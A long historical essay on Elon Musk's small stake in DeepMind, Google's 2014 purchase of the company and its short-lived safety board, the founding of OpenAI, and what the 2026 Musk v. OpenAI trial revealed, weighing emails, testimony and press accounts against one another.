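# Elon Musk's DeepMind investment, Google's purchase of DeepMind, and the founding of OpenAI

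## The people, the companies and the lawsuit that opened their emails

DeepMind is an artificial intelligence company that Demis Hassabis, Shane Legg and Mustafa Suleyman founded in London in 2010. Google has owned it since January 2014. OpenAI, the maker of the chatbot ChatGPT, started in California as a nonprofit laboratory in December 2015. Elon Musk, who runs the rocket company SpaceX and the carmaker Tesla, bought a small shareholding in DeepMind around 2012, tried unsuccessfully to stop Google from buying the company, and then co-founded OpenAI. Musk says OpenAI exists because Google got DeepMind. The order of events fits his account, but that alone proves little, and the people who were there disagree about much of the rest, so it is unclear how far the DeepMind episode explains OpenAI's founding.

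### What DeepMind was before the sale

Both companies set out to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine able to do any intellectual task a human can. Definitions vary slightly. Cyprus Mail (2026) defines AGI as intelligence comparable to a human's across a broad range of tasks, while AP's *Jury sides with OpenAI in court battle with Elon Musk* (2026) calls it a "better-than-human form of AI". Even under the weaker definition, anyone who believed in 2012 that AGI was coming had reason to worry about who would own it. Such a machine could do the work of the engineers who built it, and its owner could run as many copies as the computers allowed.

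In 2010 most academic AI researchers worked on narrow problems such as recognising speech or ranking search results, and talking about general intelligence could hurt a young scientist's credibility. DeepMind's founders made building it the company's purpose anyway. Hassabis had been a chess prodigy and a video game designer before taking a doctorate in neuroscience at University College London. Legg, a New Zealander, had written a doctoral thesis on machine superintelligence and helped to popularise the term AGI. Suleyman had worked in charity and consulting, and handled much of the company's practical side.

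Their first important backer was Founders Fund, Peter Thiel's venture capital firm in San Francisco. Thiel, like Musk, had made a fortune from the payments company PayPal. Hassabis has told interviewers that he got Thiel's attention at a party by talking about chess, particularly the balance between the bishop and the knight. Founders Fund had also invested in SpaceX, so Musk and DeepMind shared an investor early on.

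DeepMind had nothing to sell in these years. By 2013 it had a few dozen researchers and a program that taught itself to play games on the Atari 2600, a home console of the late 1970s. The program received the pixels on the screen, the score and the list of possible joystick moves, but not the rules. A neural network (a large adjustable formula, loosely modelled on brain cells) then estimated, for each move, how many points the player could expect from that moment on.

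The learning consisted of correcting those estimates. Write Q(s, a) for the network's estimate of the value of making move a when the screen shows s. The program makes the move, gains r points and sees a new screen, s′. It now has slightly better information than before, so it adjusts Q(s, a) towards

r + γ · max Q(s′, a′)

which is the points just gained plus the value of the best move a′ available on the new screen. The factor γ is a little below one, so that distant points count for less than near ones. The program also kept a store of past moves and practised on random samples from it, which stopped the network from learning only from the last few seconds of play.

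DeepMind's researchers described the results in December 2013 in *Playing Atari with Deep Reinforcement Learning*. They trained the network separately for each of seven games but kept its design and settings the same. It beat earlier programs on six of the games and an expert human player on three. It stayed far behind the human on games that reward long-term planning, such as Space Invaders. This was a long way from AGI, but one learning method had handled several quite different tasks without anyone rewriting it for each, and DeepMind wanted to scale up that ability.

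### Who the others were

Larry Page, a co-founder of Google and a friend of Musk's, was chief executive when Google bought DeepMind. Google already had its own AI group, Google Brain, which it merged with DeepMind in 2023 to form Google DeepMind.

Ilya Sutskever was a researcher at Google Brain. As a student of Geoffrey Hinton in Toronto, he had helped build the image-recognition program that in 2012 persuaded much of the field to take up neural networks. Sam Altman became president of Y Combinator, a firm that gives start-ups small investments and a few months of coaching, in 2014. Neither Altman nor Greg Brockman was an AI researcher. Brockman, the first chief technology officer of the payments company Stripe, left it in 2015 looking for something new. OpenAI had other co-founders, but the messages of Musk, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever matter most here.

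Hassabis ran DeepMind from its founding until this year. On 5 August 2026 Google announced that he was giving up its daily management to become chair of Google DeepMind and chief scientist of Alphabet, Google's parent company. *The next chapter of our AI momentum* (Pichai and Hassabis, 2026) contains the messages that Hassabis and Sundar Pichai, Google's chief executive, sent to staff. Koray Kavukcuoglu now runs the laboratory and reports to Pichai, who credits him with leading the way on the Atari program. Hassabis still leads Isomorphic Labs, Alphabet's drug-discovery company. Employees think the change shifts power from London towards Google's headquarters in California, according to *The end of an era at Google DeepMind* (Sen, 2026). Suleyman left long ago and is now chief executive of Microsoft AI, according to Gizmodo's *Google DeepMind Boss Demis Hassabis Steps Down From CEO Role*.

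### Timeline, 2010 to February 2018

- **2010:** Hassabis, Legg and Suleyman found DeepMind in London.
- **2010–11:** Founders Fund makes its first investment in DeepMind.
- **Around 2012:** Musk buys a minority stake, too small to decide what the company does.
- **March 2013:** Google buys Hinton's small company, and Sutskever joins Google with it.
- **December 2013:** DeepMind publishes its Atari results.
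- **January 2014:** Google buys DeepMind, over Musk's opposition.
- **February 2014:** Y Combinator names Altman its next president.
- **25 May 2015:** Altman emails Musk to propose a new AI laboratory.
- **Summer 2015:** Musk, Altman, Brockman and Sutskever discuss the idea over dinner in Menlo Park, California.
- **11 December 2015:** The founders announce OpenAI, three days after its legal creation.
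- **March 2016:** DeepMind's program AlphaGo beats Lee Sedol, one of the world's best players of the board game Go.
- **September 2017:** Talks among OpenAI's founders about a for-profit company, and about who would control it, break down.
- **Early 2018:** Musk proposes attaching OpenAI to Tesla, and the other founders refuse.
- **February 2018:** Musk leaves OpenAI's board. OpenAI gives a possible conflict with Tesla's own AI work as the reason.

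Altman sent his email about sixteen months after Google bought DeepMind. Anyone who argues that the purchase caused OpenAI's founding has to explain what happened in between.

### The lawsuit

Most of what outsiders now know about those months comes from a dispute over money and control. Musk first sued OpenAI, Altman and Brockman in a California state court in February 2024, withdrew that suit in June, and filed a new one in federal court on 5 August. He had given OpenAI about $38 million in its early years, and he alleged that the defendants had taken those gifts for a charity and then turned the charity into a business. Musk had by then founded a competitor, xAI, and OpenAI called the case an attempt to help xAI.

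In their *Notice of Motion and Motion for Summary Judgment* (2025), OpenAI's lawyers asked Judge Yvonne Gonzalez Rogers to throw out four claims without a trial: breach of charitable trust, unjust enrichment, fraud and constructive fraud. In January 2026 she refused to throw out the charitable trust claim. According to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk*, she thought the evidence was unclear but that Musk had an arguable case. He said he had given money on the condition that OpenAI would be open source (free for anyone to use and inspect) and stay a nonprofit. Musk dropped the fraud claims days before the trial, leaving the charitable trust and unjust enrichment claims, and a claim that Microsoft, a major investor in OpenAI, had aided the breach.

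The trial opened in Oakland, California, on 27 April 2026 and lasted three weeks. Fortune (2026) had explained beforehand that the jury's verdict would be advisory and that the judge could reject it. On 18 May, after about two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors found that Musk had sued too late, and the judge adopted the finding and dismissed the claims. Local News Matters explained that the claim against Microsoft could not succeed on its own because it depended on the charitable trust claim.

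The jury did not decide why OpenAI's founders started it, a question that matters more for this history than the verdict itself. Goldman (2026), in *Jury rules against Elon Musk in $150 billion lawsuit against OpenAI*, reported that Musk had three years to sue and that the jurors did not rule on the merits. A copy of the verdict form in The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss* (2026) confirms that they answered questions about the time limit and never reached the allegations. (The headlines give different figures for how much Musk wanted.) A verdict on the merits would have come closer to explaining the founding, but it would have depended on what the founders promised Musk, not on their motives. Gonzalez Rogers also ruled that the danger of AI to human survival, which is prominent in the founders' own explanations, was outside the scope of the trial.

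Musk called the result a "calendar technicality" and announced an appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states. Whether a deadline has passed is mostly a question of fact, and appeals courts seldom overturn findings of fact. The judge hinted as much from the bench. Musk's lawyers were preparing the appeal by 26 May, according to Swift (2026), in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims*. It is unclear how far the appeal has progressed since then. MLex's *US judge appoints mediator for antitrust claims in Musk dispute against OpenAI* (2026) reported on 1 July that Gonzalez Rogers had asked R. David Proctor, a senior federal judge from Alabama, to mediate the claims still before the trial court. These are largely about competition law and the alliance between OpenAI and Microsoft, and none depends on the events of 2012 to 2015. Swift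 and Wilts (2026), in *Musk turns to antitrust claims over OpenAI-Microsoft alliance after charity loss*, doubted that the claims would get far with a judge who had already shown scepticism.

### How the emails came out, and what they are worth

The founders' messages became public in batches, each chosen by someone with an interest in the dispute. Musk's lawyers attached emails to their court filings, especially in November 2024, to show that the founders had promised a charity. OpenAI replied on its website. In a March 2024 post, it used emails to argue that Musk had accepted the need for far more money than a nonprofit could raise. In a longer post that December, it argued that Musk himself had wanted a for-profit company under his control.

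The trial then added more documents as exhibits, and the Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) counted hundreds of pieces of evidence. AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al* describes one release, around 1 May, that included founding emails from 2015, receipts for Tesla cars, and Musk's correspondence with the video game designers Gabe Newell and Hideo Kojima. The exhibits are the best of the batches because each side could produce messages that the other would have preferred to leave out. But lawyers chose them to settle an argument about a charity, so an email about DeepMind that had no bearing on that argument could easily have been omitted.

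Messages written at the time are nonetheless the strongest evidence here. They establish dates and show what the writers thought before anyone knew how things would turn out or had a lawsuit to win. But people write emails to get things from each other. If Altman, wanting Musk's money and name, writes to Musk about the danger of Google, that is good evidence that Altman expected the subject to persuade Musk, but weaker evidence that Altman cared about it himself. Much of this also happened at dinners and on phone calls, where nobody was taking minutes.

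The best source for those is often sworn testimony, given in court or in depositions, which are recorded interviews before a trial. Lying under oath is a crime and opposing lawyers can challenge the answers, so testimony is particularly useful when a witness admits something awkward. But most of it dates from 2025 and 2026, about ten years after the events, and the witnesses had a lot to gain or lose. Brockman told the court that his stake in OpenAI was worth about $30 billion. Altman testified that OpenAI began partly because "we didn't think AGI could be under the control of any one person". In 2015 that person could have been Page or Hassabis. But Altman was speaking in an Oakland courtroom in 2026 and describing Musk's attempts to gain more control, which made it sound as if he meant Musk. Even if Altman was sincere, his statement may not tell us whom the founders had in mind when they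 started.

Musk and OpenAI agreed that Google was a major concern, but their agreement is weaker evidence than agreement between opponents usually is, because the claim helped both sides. Musk could point to Google as the reason the world needed a charity, while OpenAI's lawyers argued, as The Decoder reported, that the race against Google DeepMind had forced the company to restructure.

The remaining sources are the accounts participants have given to journalists and biographers. None were given under oath or tested by cross-examination, and several of the best stories have clearly been embellished in retelling. They are still needed because they are nearly the only evidence for some scenes, including private conversations between Musk and Page. Knowing when an account was given helps in judging it. Musk's remarks to interviewers in 2015 predate his break with Altman. His remarks from 2023,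 when he had just founded a competitor to OpenAI, need support from an email or a second witness before they can be given much weight.

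## Buying shares in DeepMind in order to watch it

Musk's connection with DeepMind began over a lunch in 2012. No recording or notes of the conversation have surfaced, and retellings differ on whether Musk was already afraid of AI beforehand.

### Lunch at the rocket factory

Musk and Hassabis met at a conference that year, according to *Inside Elon Musk's Struggle for the Future of AI* by Musk's biographer, Isaacson (2023). Hassabis told Isaacson that they "hit it off right away" and that he then visited Musk's rocket factory. In the SpaceX canteen, Musk explained that a settlement on Mars might preserve human consciousness after a world war, an asteroid strike or the collapse of civilisation. Hassabis told him to add AI to the list, because machines might become far more intelligent than people and decide to dispose of them. Musk was silent for almost a minute. He decided that Hassabis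 might be right, and soon invested $5 million in DeepMind to monitor it.

*Ego, fear and money*, a New York Times investigation (Metz, Weise and colleagues, 2023), adds that Thiel's investment fund organised the conference. In its account, Hassabis had already won over Thiel and was working his way towards Musk. Musk wanted to settle Mars to escape overpopulation and other dangers, and Hassabis replied that this would work as long as superintelligent machines didn't follow the settlers and destroy them there too. Musk hadn't thought of that and was speechless.

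Isaacson quotes Hassabis on how they met and on the visit, but gives no source for the exchange in the canteen or the long silence. Metz and colleagues interviewed more than 80 people and quote Hassabis on his first meeting with Thiel, but they don't attribute the Mars exchange to anyone either. Only Musk and Hassabis appear in the scene, so both versions presumably come from one or the other, and agreement between the versions is weaker evidence than agreement between independent witnesses.

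In an earlier account, Maureen Dowd's 2017 Vanity Fair article on Musk, Musk himself raises the danger, saying that people will need Mars as a refuge if AI turns on them. Hassabis, amused, replies that the AI would simply follow them there. AI Business' *Elon Musk Invested in DeepMind to Keep an Eye on AI's Progress* (2017), a summary of the same article, also lists fear of AI among Musk's reasons for wanting to settle Mars. If Dowd is right, Hassabis didn't introduce Musk to the risk.

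Musk was using the argument by 2014. When a CNBC interviewer suggested escaping to Mars that June, Musk answered that "the A.I. will chase us there pretty quickly", according to a transcript in *Elon Musk interested in AI safety*, a discussion on the internet forum LessWrong. Fortune's *Elon Musk says your spam filter might kill you* (2014) reported that he told an audience in San Francisco much the same in October. Isaacson was interviewing him on stage, so he heard the argument from Musk nine years before publishing the scene in which Musk learns it.

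The story has also grown in the retelling. Thiel told it on a podcast in 2025, and *musk's fear of "woke a.i." might have killed his martian dreams* (World of Weird Things, 2025), a post on a blog hostile to both men, presented it as the final blow to Musk's hopes of reaching Mars in his lifetime. But when Musk discussed the coming of AI with Isaacson in 2023, he called getting to Mars "far more pressing" than before. The lunch probably happened, and Hassabis probably made the remark about Mars. The claim that it immediately converted Musk is much less certain. Hassabis was also a founder looking for money, and a warning that his field might produce something powerful enough to hunt people across the solar system was a fairly good way to interest an investor.

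### The size of the stake

Isaacson's figure of $5 million can be checked because British companies have to file lists of their shareholders with Companies House, a public register. Pulse's *Peter Thiel's fund owned more shares than DeepMind's cofounders*, a reprint of a Business Insider article, gives holdings from one of these lists. The percentages below are based on the total of 16,406,358 shares.

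| Shareholder | Shares | Percentage |
|---|---|---|
| Founders Fund | 4,490,487 | 27.4% |
| Demis Hassabis | 3,435,605 | 20.9% |
| Mustafa Suleyman | 867,672 | 5.3% |
| Shane Legg | 736,406 | 4.5% |
| Elon Musk Revocable Trust | 505,051 | 3.1% |
| Geoffrey Hinton | 13,126 | 0.1% |

If Musk paid $5 million for his 505,051 shares, they cost $9.90 each. At exactly that price, $5 million buys 505,050.5 shares, and a price one cent higher or lower would have changed his holding by about 500 shares. This looks like a single purchase of $5 million at a price set in dollars, so Isaacson's figure is very likely correct. At $9.90 a share, all 16.4 million DeepMind shares were worth about $162 million.

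The date of Musk's investment is less clear. Companies House lists new share issues on 12 March 2012 and 28 March 2013, with none in between, and more in April, June and December 2013. Metz and colleagues place the conference about two years after Hassabis met Thiel in 2010. If the lunch came after March 2012, Musk bought existing shares from another investor, paid first and received his shares later, or didn't invest until 2013. The usual date of 2012 is safe for the meeting, but the purchase may have come later.

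Metz and colleagues say only that Musk made a profit. How much depends on what Google paid, which press reports have put at $400 million, $600 million and $650 million. A proportional share would have brought him about $12.3 million, $18.5 million or $20 million, or between two and a half and four times his money. The true figure may differ because employees' share options would have reduced everyone's portion. DeepMind also filed notice in December 2013 of a change to the rights attached to its shares, so some classes may have received more than others.

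### What 3% of a company can do

British law gives a small shareholder the annual accounts and a vote. DeepMind's accounts for 2012 were the abbreviated accounts that small companies may file, and nobody could have followed AI research by reading them. Musk also could not force the company to do anything. Shareholders need 5% of the votes to make the directors call a meeting, more than 25% to block a change to the company's constitution, and more than half to remove a director. If every share carried one vote, Musk had too few votes to make the directors call a meeting, though Founders Fund had enough to block a constitutional change by itself.

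Musk was equally weak against a buyer, because his 3% stake gave him no veto over a sale to Google. He could refuse to sell his own shares, but once a bidder has acquired 90% of the shares it has offered to buy, the law lets it compel the remaining owners to sell on the same terms. Agreements among a start-up's investors often set a lower threshold.

Musk would have learned more as a director, because directors take part in a company's decisions and have a right to see its records. Companies House records the appointment of Luke Nosek, a Founders Fund partner and friend of Musk's, in 2011, and of Jaan Tallinn, one of the programmers behind Skype, in January 2012. Musk does not appear among the directors. Tallinn also feared that AI could wipe out humanity, and he owned less of the company than Musk did. A commenter on *DeepMind was funded by Jaan Tallinn and Peter Thiel*, evidently Tallinn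 himself, puts his fund's final holding at about 1%. An investor could apparently watch DeepMind more closely than Musk did, with a smaller stake. Even directors had limited power, though, and a DeepMind spokesperson told Business Insider that the founders always held a majority on the board.

Musk did have informal access to DeepMind, since founders return a famous investor's calls and he had a friend on the board. A LessWrong commenter who wondered how buying shares helped anybody monitor AI guessed that companies might tell investors things they told nobody else. That seems right for DeepMind, which didn't publish its Atari results until December 2013. But Musk also shared information about the company. According to Isaacson, within a few weeks of the lunch he was describing DeepMind to Larry Page, whose company later bought it.

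### The reasons Musk gave

Musk's earliest known public explanation dates from 17 June 2014, nearly five months after the sale. When CNBC's Julia Boorstin asked about his recent investment in Vicarious, a start-up trying to emulate the human brain, he brought up DeepMind himself. He said he wasn't after a return: "I like to just keep an eye on what's going on with artificial intelligence" (Newman, 2014, *Elon Musk*, TIME). He thought there was "potentially a dangerous outcome" and mentioned the film *The Terminator*. Another interviewer, Kelly Evans, asked what anyone could do about such dangers. Musk replied, "I don't know," according to the partial transcript in *Tesla CEO Elon Musk fears the potential dangerous outcomes of artificial intelligence* (2014), on the broadcaster Glenn Beck's website.

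By then Musk's shares were gone, and since he had failed to stop the sale, he had some reason to remember his investment as vigilance. But OpenAI didn't exist yet, and he had no lawsuit to win. "I don't know" is also an odd thing to say for someone inventing a noble motive, since he was admitting that he had no plan for what to do if he saw something alarming. His investment in Vicarious is better evidence than anything he said, because it gave him a view into another AI company after he had lost his view into DeepMind.

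He gave the same reason when OpenAI launched in December 2015, in an interview with the journalist Steven Levy that Emerj described. Musk also told Levy that he planned to visit OpenAI's office every week to find out "whether we are close to something dangerous or not". He could hardly have done that at DeepMind, as a 3% shareholder living in Los Angeles. Co-founding a laboratory was therefore a much better way to watch AI than owning shares in one, and in this respect OpenAI continued what Musk had been trying to do at DeepMind.

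By 2017 Musk was talking more about how fast AI was improving. He told Vanity Fair that the investment "gave me more visibility into the rate at which things were improving", and he thought the rate was accelerating. Scarola's *Elon Musk Invested in an A.I. Company Just to Keep Tabs* treated this as a revelation about his motive, although Musk had already explained the motive on television in 2014. The 2017 remark itself describes what he got from the investment and doesn't establish why he made it.

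Musk made all of these statements to journalists. He later testified under oath in the lawsuit, but neither side's case depended on why he had bought shares in DeepMind. AP's *Elon Musk tells his side of OpenAI's beginnings* (2026), which covers his second day on the stand, focuses on the nonprofit and the money he gave it. To his credit, he has given the same explanation since 2014, but repeating it doesn't confirm that it is true.

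### Profit and friends

Profit may have been a welcome extra for Musk, but it's a poor explanation for why he chose DeepMind. Forbes put his fortune at around $2 billion in 2012, so his $5 million investment was about a quarter of one per cent of it, and doubling or tripling that sum would have made no difference to his life. According to *DeepMind and Google*, a 2019 article in the Economist's magazine 1843, Thiel supplied £1.4 million of the first £2 million, and he and other early backers earned a return of 5,000%. Musk invested later, at a much higher price, and made at most about four times his money if the reported prices are right, a return he couldn't have known in advance.

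Metz and colleagues point out that Musk broke his own informal rule by investing in a company he didn't run. He didn't keep the rule very strictly, though. In 2011 he had invested in Stripe, Brockman's employer, where Thiel was also an investor. His DeepMind investment therefore doesn't necessarily suggest that he saw something special in AI.

This strengthens the social explanation. Thiel's fund was DeepMind's largest shareholder, had a director on its board, had invested in SpaceX and ran the conference where Musk met Hassabis. Without those connections, Musk might never have heard of DeepMind or had the chance to invest. But they don't explain why he accepted, and people in the same circle wanted different things from AI. According to the 1843 article, Thiel said in 2009 that his biggest worry was that the Singularity would take too long to arrive, not that robots would rise up. The Singularity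 is the moment when machines begin to improve themselves faster than humans can follow.

Musk most likely got the opportunity to invest through Thiel's circle and took it mainly to see what DeepMind was doing. It is harder to say how much he was motivated by fear and how much by curiosity, since someone who simply found AI fascinating would also have wanted to follow DeepMind's work.

### Paying for the thing you fear

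A commenter in the 2014 LessWrong discussion thought Musk's motives were beside the point. DeepMind was doing ordinary AI research, the commenter argued, not working on how to make AI safe, so Musk was paying for unsafe AI whatever he intended. Five million dollars mattered far more to DeepMind than to him. If a researcher cost $200,000 a year in salary, office space and computers, it would pay for 25 of them for a year, and DeepMind had fewer than 100 staff when Google bought it. (If Musk bought his shares from another investor, the money went to the seller and the objection loses most of its force.)

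DeepMind's work would probably have gone on without Musk's money. By the end of 2012, according to Metz and colleagues, both Google and Facebook were trying to acquire the company, so it could have raised $5 million elsewhere. This would have been doubtful in 2010, when hardly anyone wanted to fund AGI and Thiel's first investment may well have been decisive. Any other small shareholder could have said the same as Musk, and together the shareholders paid for the whole company, but his own contribution probably sped up the research very little.

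If DeepMind could easily replace Musk's money, however, he had little to bargain with. He couldn't slow the research by threatening to withdraw his investment, because a shareholder normally can't demand his money back from the company and has to find somebody else to buy his shares.

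## Google's purchase, Musk's attempt to stop it, and the safety board

Musk may have drawn Google's attention to DeepMind, which he later tried to stop Google from buying. He had known Larry Page for more than a decade and often stayed at Page's house in Palo Alto, and he told Page about DeepMind soon after his lunch with Hassabis. Isaacson describes the conversation as part of a long late-night argument in which Musk kept raising the dangers of AI and Page kept dismissing them. Sebastian Mallaby's biography of Hassabis, *The Infinity Machine* (2026), makes it sound more like Musk was bragging about an investment.

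The tip probably made little difference. Google and Facebook were both pursuing DeepMind by the end of 2012, and nobody has suggested that Musk alerted Facebook. Page also saw a demonstration of the Atari program, and Metz and colleagues say his enthusiasm began then.

### Why Hassabis sold

Hassabis had always told his staff that DeepMind would stay independent, because he thought independence was the best protection against its technology becoming dangerous. He changed his mind because of an auction in late 2012, when Geoffrey Hinton and two of his students, including Sutskever, put themselves up for sale after the Chinese internet company Baidu had offered them $12 million. DeepMind bid and soon dropped out. Microsoft left when the price passed $30 million, came back at $37 million and left again. Hinton stopped the bidding at $44 million, while it was still rising, because the three wanted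 to work for Google.

That was almost $15 million per person, about three times Musk's whole investment in DeepMind. Hassabis employed a few dozen researchers with similar skills, and any of the bidders could now try to hire them away. According to Metz and colleagues, he decided he had no choice but to sell.

Hal Hodson wrote in *DeepMind and Google* that Hassabis did have a choice, because DeepMind had plenty of cash and Hassabis had sketched out a plan to pay for the research by designing games. The two accounts can both be true, since a company can have enough money for this year's salaries and still lose its staff to a competitor who offers them several times as much. Hassabis also knew that games were an unreliable source of income, having closed his own studio, Elixir, in 2005 after several of its titles flopped. By late 2012, according to Mallaby, Thiel didn't want to invest any more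 because DeepMind had become too expensive for him and too mainstream for his taste in unfashionable ideas.

Hassabis has said he sold because Page offered him a short cut. By his account, Page asked why he should spend years building a business like Google when he could use the one that already existed. Hassabis disliked raising money and wanted to get on with the science, and Mallaby thinks the deciding factor was Google's promise of enough computing power. Axios' *How Google DeepMind is winning the AI financing race* (2026) concludes from the biography that the sale gave DeepMind a parent company with a steady supply of cash, which OpenAI and its competitor Anthropic still lack.

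DeepMind's later spending supports him. It lost £282 million in 2017, when it spent £200 million on staff alone and billed other parts of Alphabet only £54 million. The loss was about $360 million at that year's exchange rate, more than half the highest reported purchase price for the company. Some of that spending happened only because Google was paying, and an independent DeepMind would have grown more slowly. OpenAI and Anthropic have since raised billions without being acquired, but no AGI laboratory had done so by 2013.

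### From the birthday party to the sale

According to Mallaby, Page approached Hassabis at Musk's birthday party in June 2013. Hassabis then spent much of the year negotiating terms. He wanted DeepMind to operate as a separate entity, using Google's money and computers while keeping control of its work.

Facebook was still trying to buy DeepMind too. Metz and colleagues found that Mark Zuckerberg offered the founders a bigger payout than Google did but would not accept their conditions on how a buyer could use the technology. Mallaby adds that Hassabis sounded Zuckerberg out and was disappointed that he didn't consider AI more important than virtual reality or 3D printing. Both accounts make DeepMind look principled, and both probably come from DeepMind's side. According to other reports, Facebook ended the talks.

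Jaan Tallinn, the Skype programmer who joined DeepMind's board in 2012, partly supports the founders' version. About three years after the sale, he told The Guardian that Google's offer "wasn't the best one on the table in pure financial terms". He said DeepMind took it partly because Google promised a neutral ethics and safety board. But he also said he hadn't been privy to the details of the negotiations, which is surprising for a director and suggests that the founders handled the sale largely by themselves.

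In December 2013 Google inspected DeepMind's code. DeepMind had no sales or customers to examine, so Google had to judge its software and roughly 75 employees. The deal became public on 26 January 2014, when Google confirmed it to the technology site Re/code.

### Why nobody agrees on the price

Google declined to say what it had paid. Payne (2014), in *Google to buy artificial intelligence startup DeepMind*, quoted a Re/code report that the price was $400 million and that Page had led the deal himself. The same day, Efrati (2014), in *Google Beat Facebook for DeepMind, Creates Ethics Board*, put the price at more than $500 million. Slashdot's *Google Buys UK AI Startup Deep Mind* included both numbers. Later reports gave higher figures.

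| Source | Published | Price |
|---|---|---|
| Re/code, quoted by Payne | January 2014 | $400 million |
| Efrati | January 2014 | more than $500 million |
| The Guardian | about January 2017 | £400 million |
| *DeepMind and Google* | 2019 | $600 million |
| Metz and colleagues | December 2023 | $650 million |

Some of the disagreement may come from confusing pounds with dollars. A pound bought about $1.65 in January 2014, so £400 million was about $660 million, which is very close to the figure from Metz and colleagues. Re/code's figure was $400 million. Someone may have written dollars instead of pounds at the start, or a British newspaper may later have written pounds instead of dollars.

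The reporters may also have counted different things. Re/code's sources described the deal as largely a way to hire AI talent. In such deals, the buyer often pays the shareholders at once and holds back some of the money for employees who stay. DeepMind's founders and early employees had to wait years for part of their money. In 2019 Hodson thought Hassabis's stock was probably worth about £100 million, and a source told him that Alphabet had pushed back the founders' payment date by two years. A reporter who left out this deferred money would have reported a lower price.

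Google probably paid between $600 million and $650 million for DeepMind. Those figures come from the two investigations based on the most interviews. Hodson had 25 sources, and Metz and colleagues had more than 80. Even at $650 million, Google would have paid less than $9 million per employee, well below the rate it had paid for Hinton's group.

### The call from the closet

In Isaacson's account, Musk heard about the sale at the end of 2013, about six months after Page had approached Hassabis at Musk's party. Luke Nosek, the Founders Fund partner on DeepMind's board, may have known about the talks and kept them confidential, as directors are supposed to, or the founders may have told him as little as they told Tallinn. Either way, Musk learned very late about the event he would most have wanted to know about, even though he was a shareholder.

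Musk and Nosek tried to put together enough money to stop Google. During a party in Los Angeles, they spent an hour in an upstairs closet on Skype with Hassabis. Isaacson quotes Musk as arguing that AI's future "should not be controlled by Larry". He links this to a quarrel at Musk's 2013 birthday party, where Page supposedly called Musk a speciesist, although other accounts date that quarrel to 2015. Fortune (2023) and Business Insider's *Musk once tried to stop Google's DeepMind acquisition in 2014* (2023) both retell the scene from Isaacson, so they don't confirm it. Mallaby reports that Musk tried to buy the company, and there is little reason to doubt that he did, but the exact words Isaacson quotes are less certain.

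None of these accounts gives the amount Musk and Nosek raised or offered. Forbes put Musk's fortune at $8.4 billion early in 2014, so he could afford $650 million on paper, but nearly all of his wealth was in Tesla and SpaceX shares. He would have had to sell some, borrow against them or find partners, and then pay for the research every year. Google had almost $59 billion in cash and securities at the end of 2013 and could easily afford both the purchase and the research.

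Business Insider also reported that Musk's last-minute attempt never reached DeepMind's board. The attempt may still have been serious, since Tallinn knew little even about Google's successful offer. If the founders were running the sale themselves, Musk only needed to persuade Hassabis, and an hour-long Skype call was a reasonable way to try.

Founders Fund could have strengthened Musk's position. It held about 27% of the shares, so it could have refused to sell and probably could have stopped Google from forcing out the remaining owners. But the firm stood to make a very large profit, and it had to answer to its own investors. Nosek seems to have helped Musk as a friend, without committing the firm's votes.

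Suleyman later remarked that DeepMind's billionaire backers didn't really have the founders' backs. If Suleyman already felt that way in 2013, Musk's chances were poor however much money he had raised, because he was asking the founders to turn down Google's money and computers and depend on men whose support at least one of them doubted. Musk's argument that Page should not control the future of AI was also weak, because it seemed to apply equally to Musk. If he had bought DeepMind, it would have been just as dependent on one rich man. Accounts conflict on whether Musk or Page promised it more autonomy.

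Musk's failure to buy DeepMind may matter more to the origins of OpenAI than the attempt itself. Metz and colleagues write that Musk built his own laboratory because he was convinced that Page was wrong about AI and because he was angry at losing DeepMind. They don't attribute this explanation to anyone, but it fits Musk's behaviour, since he tried to outbid Google for DeepMind before he helped to start OpenAI.

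### What the founders got in return

DeepMind's founders would sell only if nobody could use its technology for military purposes and an independent board of technologists and ethicists oversaw its AGI technology. Of the three founders, Suleyman was the keenest to have the board, according to Mallaby. This promise is unusually well documented for a private deal, because Efrati reported it on the day the sale became public, citing two people familiar with the terms. The report came out before OpenAI existed and before anyone had a reputation to repair.

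The board was powerful on paper. Hodson reported that Google and DeepMind signed a contract called the Ethics and Safety Review Agreement, drawn up by senior barristers in London, in the year before the purchase. Under the contract, if DeepMind ever created AGI, an Ethics Board would control the core technology, and Google could not take it over unilaterally. One source told Hodson that all three founders sat on this board. His description of the contract also rests on a single unnamed person, who was familiar with the transaction and considered the legal protection solid. DeepMind would not answer detailed questions about the contract.

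Even if that person was right, the contract had a large gap, because it covered AGI, which did not exist, and Hodson reported no comparable power over anything DeepMind might build before then. Somebody would also have had to decide that a particular system counted as AGI, and Google would have had a strong reason to say that it didn't, to avoid giving up control of what might be its most valuable possession. More fundamentally, Google could probably have had the contract changed. As DeepMind's only shareholder, it could ordinarily appoint new directors, and two companies that both want to change a contract between them can usually do so.

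The founders' best protection was probably their staff. Many employees felt more attached to Hassabis and his mission than to Google, and Hodson argued that Google would rather have them work for it at arm's length than lose them to Facebook or Apple. That gave Hassabis some bargaining power even without a board, but only as long as his researchers were willing to follow him.

Arguments over military work have continued despite the 2014 condition banning it. Fortune reported that DeepMind's employees in Britain voted in May 2026 to unionise over the company's military AI contracts, amid an internal backlash against a deal with the Pentagon.

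### One meeting at SpaceX

The safety board first met on 14 August 2015, more than eighteen months after the sale, in a conference room just outside Musk's office at SpaceX. Musk, who was a member, attended with Page, Hassabis, Google chairman Eric Schmidt, LinkedIn co-founder Reid Hoffman and a few others.

It was odd to call this group independent, since Page and Schmidt ran the company that the board was supposed to restrain, Musk had tried to buy DeepMind, and Altman had already written to Musk in May proposing a new laboratory. One of the other attendees may have been an ethicist, but neither Isaacson nor Metz and colleagues name one. It is also unclear whether these people were the Ethics Board of Hodson's contract or a looser advisory group. Isaacson calls it a "safety council", and the companies never published a list of members.

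Neither account reports that the meeting decided anything. Isaacson says it was the council's first and last, and that Musk dismissed the council as basically worthless, in cruder language. Musk was hardly neutral, but it is difficult to defend a board that took a year and a half to meet and met only once.

Hassabis described the board more positively in January 2016, when The Guardian asked him about it at a press conference on AlphaGo. "We have convened our ethics board, that's progressing very well," he said. He called it an internal board whose purpose for the moment was to educate its own members, and said nothing major enough to announce had happened. If Isaacson is right, the board had met once by then and would not meet again. Two of the people at that meeting had just helped to launch OpenAI, a competitor. Hassabis told another interviewer that year that the board consisted of philosophers,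 lawyers and businesspeople, and that DeepMind would probably disclose their names shortly, but the names were still secret in 2019.

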